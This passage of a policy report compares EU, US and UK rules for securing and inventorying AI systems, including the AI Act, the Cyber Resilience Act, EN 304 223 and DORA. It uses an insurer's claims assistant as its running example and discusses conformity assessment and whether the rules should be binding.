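| Securing and documenting high-risk AI systems | Binding in the EU from December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually the provider; authorities afterwards |
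| Inventory of IT assets at EU financial firms | Binding since January 2025 | Financial supervisors |
| Inventory of AI uses at US agencies | Binding on the agencies | GAO and inspectors general |
| Attestations and SBOMs for US agencies | Contractual; each agency decides | The agency that buys |
| EN 304 223, the UK code, NIST's AI profile, the G7 elements | Voluntary | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it |

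The fifth row matters most to an insurer in the EU, whose firmest duty to keep an inventory comes from financial regulation rather than any law on AI. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms, including most insurers, to identify their information and IT assets, map the links between the critical ones and keep the inventories up to date. The Act doesn't mention AI models, but its definitions are broad enough to cover the claims assistant and the letters it was trained on.

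### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of its security duties on "high-risk" systems. These are either AI for listed uses, such as recruitment, or safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The claims assistant probably isn't high-risk, because the list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but not letters about burst pipes. A model the insurer used to set health premiums would be high-risk.

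Article 15 of the act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to change their behaviour. It lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Providers must also write technical documentation that covers where the training data came from, how they selected and cleaned it, and what cyber security measures they use. A team that already tracks provenance would have much of this information.

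These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

A system already in use before the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Monthly retraining with the same method probably isn't a significant change, but switching to a new base model probably is. To claim the exemption, a company would need to show which version it was running before that date and what it has changed since, and a dated inventory would provide that evidence.

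The act also requires a contract covering some of the guidance on suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider will receive. The 2026 amendments add fines for breaking this rule. People who share components under an open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that downloads such a model from a hub would probably struggle to get a written agreement from the model's publisher.

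According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), firms with fewer than 750 employees can now use simplified documentation if they fall within certain financial limits. Outside assessors must accept the simplified form.

### The largest general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025. They must document training and testing, inform the companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. Publishers of open models are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model is among the largest. For the largest models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, Article 55 also requires adversarial testing, incident reports and "adequate" cyber security for the model and its physical infrastructure. The 2026 amendments postponed none of these duties and, according to the guide *Digital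 Omnibus on AI*, rolled back nothing already in force.

A code of practice from July 2025 partly specifies what "adequate" means. For example, signatories should keep a secure register of all the devices and locations that hold a model's weights. The code is voluntary, and legislators noted in the 2026 amendments that following it creates no presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities don't have to assume a signatory complies. But providers may rely on an approved code to show that they meet their obligations.

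The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models and has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments also gave the office sole authority over most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as a chatbot from a large AI company. Unlike a customer, who can only ask, the office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to preserve documents.

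The insurer's fine-tuning uses far too little computing power to make the insurer a provider of a general-purpose model. It benefits from the rules mainly as a customer, because the maker of its base model may now be required to give it documentation that used to be voluntary.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software that companies put on the EU market. An assistant that the insurer uses only in-house is not on the market, but the insurer also lets a partner firm run a compressed copy. The definitions in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act* include products supplied free of charge in the course of business, so the insurer could count as a manufacturer if it offers the assistant under its own name. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and passes it on also takes over the manufacturer's duties,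 at least for the part it changed.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. It must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", according to the text quoted in *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, a glossary entry on the act. Manufacturers don't have to publish it, but authorities can demand it with a reasoned request.

This minimum falls well short of an SBOM for AI. The act defines a component as software or hardware, and software as computer code. Weights and training data are arguably neither, so a manufacturer could leave them out. The minimum also covers only top-level dependencies, which excludes libraries installed by other libraries. Many victims of the March attack on LiteLLM had installed it through another library, so a minimal SBOM would not have listed it.

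The reporting duties already apply, including to products sold before they began. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident has to follow a timetable, which The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after learning of the problem |
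| Full notification | 72 hours after learning of it |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
| Final report on an incident | One month |

Reports go through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, and also reach a national response team. The act defines a vulnerability as any weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include prompt injection. If a claimant's hidden instruction made the partner's copy send out another customer's file, the insurer might have 24 hours to report it. The insurer could meet that deadline only if it knew which customers had a copy and which version they ran. It would therefore need those records more than a year before the duty to keep an SBOM begins.

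Breaking the act's main requirements can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). From December 2027, the act will also require the products it covers to have secure default settings and, in most cases, at least five years of free security updates. The 2023 guidelines recommend secure defaults, but EN 304 223 omits them.

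The Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the act in July. The guidance isn't binding, but authorities are expected to consult it so that they interpret the act consistently, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

### Does following EN 304 223 prove compliance?

Following EN 304 223 does not give a presumption of conformity under either law. The usual way to get one is to follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request. It gives the presumption only once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Common specifications adopted by the Commission and some European cyber security certificates can have the same effect. EN 304 223 is neither of these, and although it is a European Standard, it is not presented as a harmonised one. ETSI mentions the AI Act only to explain how the roles in the standard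 correspond to those in the act. The Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

A company can still use EN 304 223 to organise its work and reuse the results. Its records of training data, for example, would fit into the AI Act's technical documentation. But the company would have to show an authority how it meets each legal requirement, because an EN 304 223 report wouldn't shift the burden of proof.

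A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cyber security requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* dates this provision to 2 August 2026, but it has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. Manufacturers subject to both laws can also prepare a single set of technical documents.

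The shortcut has a weakness because the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements don't mention poisoned training data. Recital 51, in the act's introduction, says that the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should take data poisoning into account, but recitals create no duties of their own. Much will depend on whether authorities expect manufacturers to follow the recital.

### What remains in the United States

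President Trump revoked the executive order behind NIST's AI profile on 20 January 2025. The profile is still available, but a private company must follow it only if a contract requires it.

From 2022, the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain a signed statement from software suppliers that they followed practices drawn from the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). Memorandum M-26-05 withdrew that instruction in January 2026 and left each agency to set terms according to its own risks. Agencies may still ask for the statement or for a software bill of materials (SBOM), so a supplier to several agencies may now face several sets of terms or none.

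CISA's 2024 guide for government buyers offers wording for such terms. One of its questions, quoted in the Eclipse Foundation's *CRA Standardisation request*, is whether the supplier provides a machine-readable SBOM for all the software components in the product. That covers more than the EU's minimum of top-level dependencies, but it also leaves out weights and datasets, so a buyer of AI would have to add them.

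A supplier can be held liable for a false signed statement to a US agency even if nobody verifies it at the time. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly lies to get paid can owe three times the government's losses.

Agencies must still publish inventories of their AI uses under the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and later White House instructions. GAO and the inspectors general found the resulting inventories incomplete. The requirement covers uses, not models or datasets, and it doesn't bind private companies.

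Defence law goes further on security. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and build that framework into procurement rules. The framework must cover dangers such as data poisoning and tampering. The section applies to the Pentagon, so the terms bind suppliers only once they appear in their contracts.

Some states have their own rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its promises, but they can't inspect its systems.

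### The United Kingdom

The UK's code of practice is voluntary and would remain so after the planned update to match EN 304 223. UK companies still have duties under other laws. For example, an insurer that leaks customers' letters can face a fine under data protection law whether or not it follows the code.

The UK has turned part of such a code into law before. It published a voluntary code for connected consumer devices in 2018, and ETSI based a standard on it. Since April 2024, British law has required three of the code's measures: no universal default passwords, a way to report vulnerabilities, and a stated minimum period for security updates. The government chose measures that were cheap and easy to check and left the rest voluntary.

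### How assessors test conformity

EN 304 223 refers readers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for how to evaluate a system against its provisions. In January 2026, a month after ETSI adopted EN 304 223, Wired-Gov described TS 104 216 as still in development.

Certification under a management standard is better established. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An outside auditor checks whether the organisation has processes for identifying and treating AI risks, and whether staff follow them. The standard's controls include documenting the data, tools and computing resources behind each AI system. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

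Such a certificate applies to the organisation, not the model, and the auditor doesn't try to poison the training data or inject prompts. It also covers only a stated scope, which may be one product or one office, and a company can leave out controls if it gives reasons. When a supplier presents a certificate, the insurer should ask for the scope and the list of controls that apply. The certificate is of almost no use to the insurer if the scope excludes the fine-tuning service that will receive the insurer's letters.

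Under both EU laws, companies normally declare their own compliance. For most products under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer assesses its own product, signs a declaration and takes legal responsibility for it. Independent bodies must check some higher-risk products, such as firewalls. The Commission wants enough of these bodies in place by 11 December 2026, according to Stanislavova. Under the AI Act, biometric systems are the only listed use that may need an outside assessor, so the insurer could assess its own premium-setting model.

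The value of a self-declaration depends on what happens if it is false. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep their documents for at least ten years, and authorities can demand those documents, withdraw the product and impose fines. EN 304 223 sets no penalty for a company that falsely claims to follow it. The insurer can add one by writing the claim into the contract, with a right to inspect the evidence and to end the contract if the claim is false.

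### What would count as proof of an inventory?

ETSI's provision on inventories is a good test case because it is short and firm but doesn't specify what evidence would show compliance. An assessor could examine it word by word.

| Wording | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "maintain" | A spreadsheet created the week before the audit | A change history that matches the dates of model releases |
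| "comprehensive" | A policy telling staff to register assets | Running systems, chosen by the assessor, that all appear in the inventory |
| "their assets" | A list without owners | Named owners who can explain what each asset does |
| "interdependencies" | A diagram from the design stage | A successful trace from one dataset to every service built on it |

An assessor can test an AI asset inventory in both directions, as financial auditors do with a stock list. The assessor first picks entries from the inventory and finds the real assets, for instance by recomputing the hash of the November model. This catches entries that are wrong or out of date. The assessor then picks assets from cloud accounts, servers and download logs and looks for them in the inventory, which catches omissions that the first test can't.

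The assessor has to choose the second sample, because a company that has forgotten an asset won't offer it for inspection. A larger sample is also more likely to reveal omissions. If the inventory omits one asset in ten, a random sample of 20 assets has about a 12% chance of including none of the omitted ones, while a sample of 45 has less than a 1% chance. A firm with only a dozen AI assets could have all of them checked.

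The assessor would learn more from a practical exercise than from either sample. They could invent a report that a website in the training data was compromised between two dates, then time how long the insurer takes to name the affected models and services. The inventory works if the team finds the letter-sorting service as well as the claims assistant, but if the search takes three days and several phone calls, the inventory probably exists mainly for the audit.

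Not every gap in the inventory should lead to a failed assessment. A missing entry for an engineer's week-old experiment is a minor fault, unless the experiment can read the claims archive. Leaving out the email tool is serious, because if it were compromised it could send customers' files to strangers. An assessor who treated these gaps as equal would give the company the wrong priorities.

### Should the guidance become mandatory?

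The main argument for binding rules is the one EU legislators made when they passed the Cyber Resilience Act, that products reach the market with poor security and too few updates, and that buyers lack the information to choose better ones. Model publishers have weak incentives to document their work, which fits this argument.

Contracts alone seem unlikely to lead most organisations to use software bills of materials (SBOMs) fully. In a survey by ENISA (2026), 78% of respondents said their organisations had begun to adopt SBOMs, but only 9% had a mature, fully automated process. Only 26% mentioned meeting contract terms or winning bids as a benefit. The survey covers SBOMs in general, and the figures for AI components are probably lower.

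The most common objection to these rules is that they burden small developers, and EU legislators now partly agree. In the 2026 amendments, they acknowledged that complying with the AI Act had cost more than expected and that most European companies are small. They also weakened a duty to train staff in AI, reasoning that strict obligations wouldn't suit every company. But they mostly kept the security duties and offered simpler forms, lower fines and more time. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly gives open-source foundations lighter duties and no fines. The burden on small developers is a good reason to scale the rules to a company's size, but it does little to justify exempting a large company that releases its models for free.

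When the Trump administration cut back the software rules in 2025 and 2026, it argued that they had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Paper compliance is a real danger, and Erfan and colleagues found thousands of SBOMs for AI that satisfied the file format but contained almost no information. However, nobody had asked for those files or checked them. The better remedy is to keep asking for the file and check its contents, for example by making a supplier trace one component on request.

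Rules can also become outdated quickly, which is why ANSSI and others prefer measures based on a risk assessment. EU legislators took the same view when they dropped a planned compulsory template for monitoring high-risk systems, so that providers could tailor their own. The Cyber Resilience Act requires "state of the art" protection for data without naming any algorithm. Stanislavova notes that this standard may soon rise, because the NSA and eight large technology companies have just urged organisations to adopt encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A law that named today's algorithms would already need amending. But this flexibility also makes the guidance vague and hard to apply, and Meta gave legal uncertainty as a reason for refusing to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

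These objections are convincing against making all of EN 304 223 compulsory. Its unqualified requirement that systems withstand attacks would put nearly every language-model assistant in breach. The objections are much weaker against requiring a short record of facts that any developer can provide: the version and hash of each model, the name of its base model, and the sources of its training data or a statement that they are unknown. None of these is likely to go out of date soon, and an assessor can check the first two in minutes.

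The EU might not need a new law for part of this. The Cyber Resilience Act lets the Commission specify the format and elements of the SBOM, and the Commission took part in the G7 work on what an SBOM for AI should contain. It could try to add models and datasets before the SBOM duty begins in December 2027. Lawyers would probably dispute whether a file of weights counts as software, so legislators may have to settle that first.
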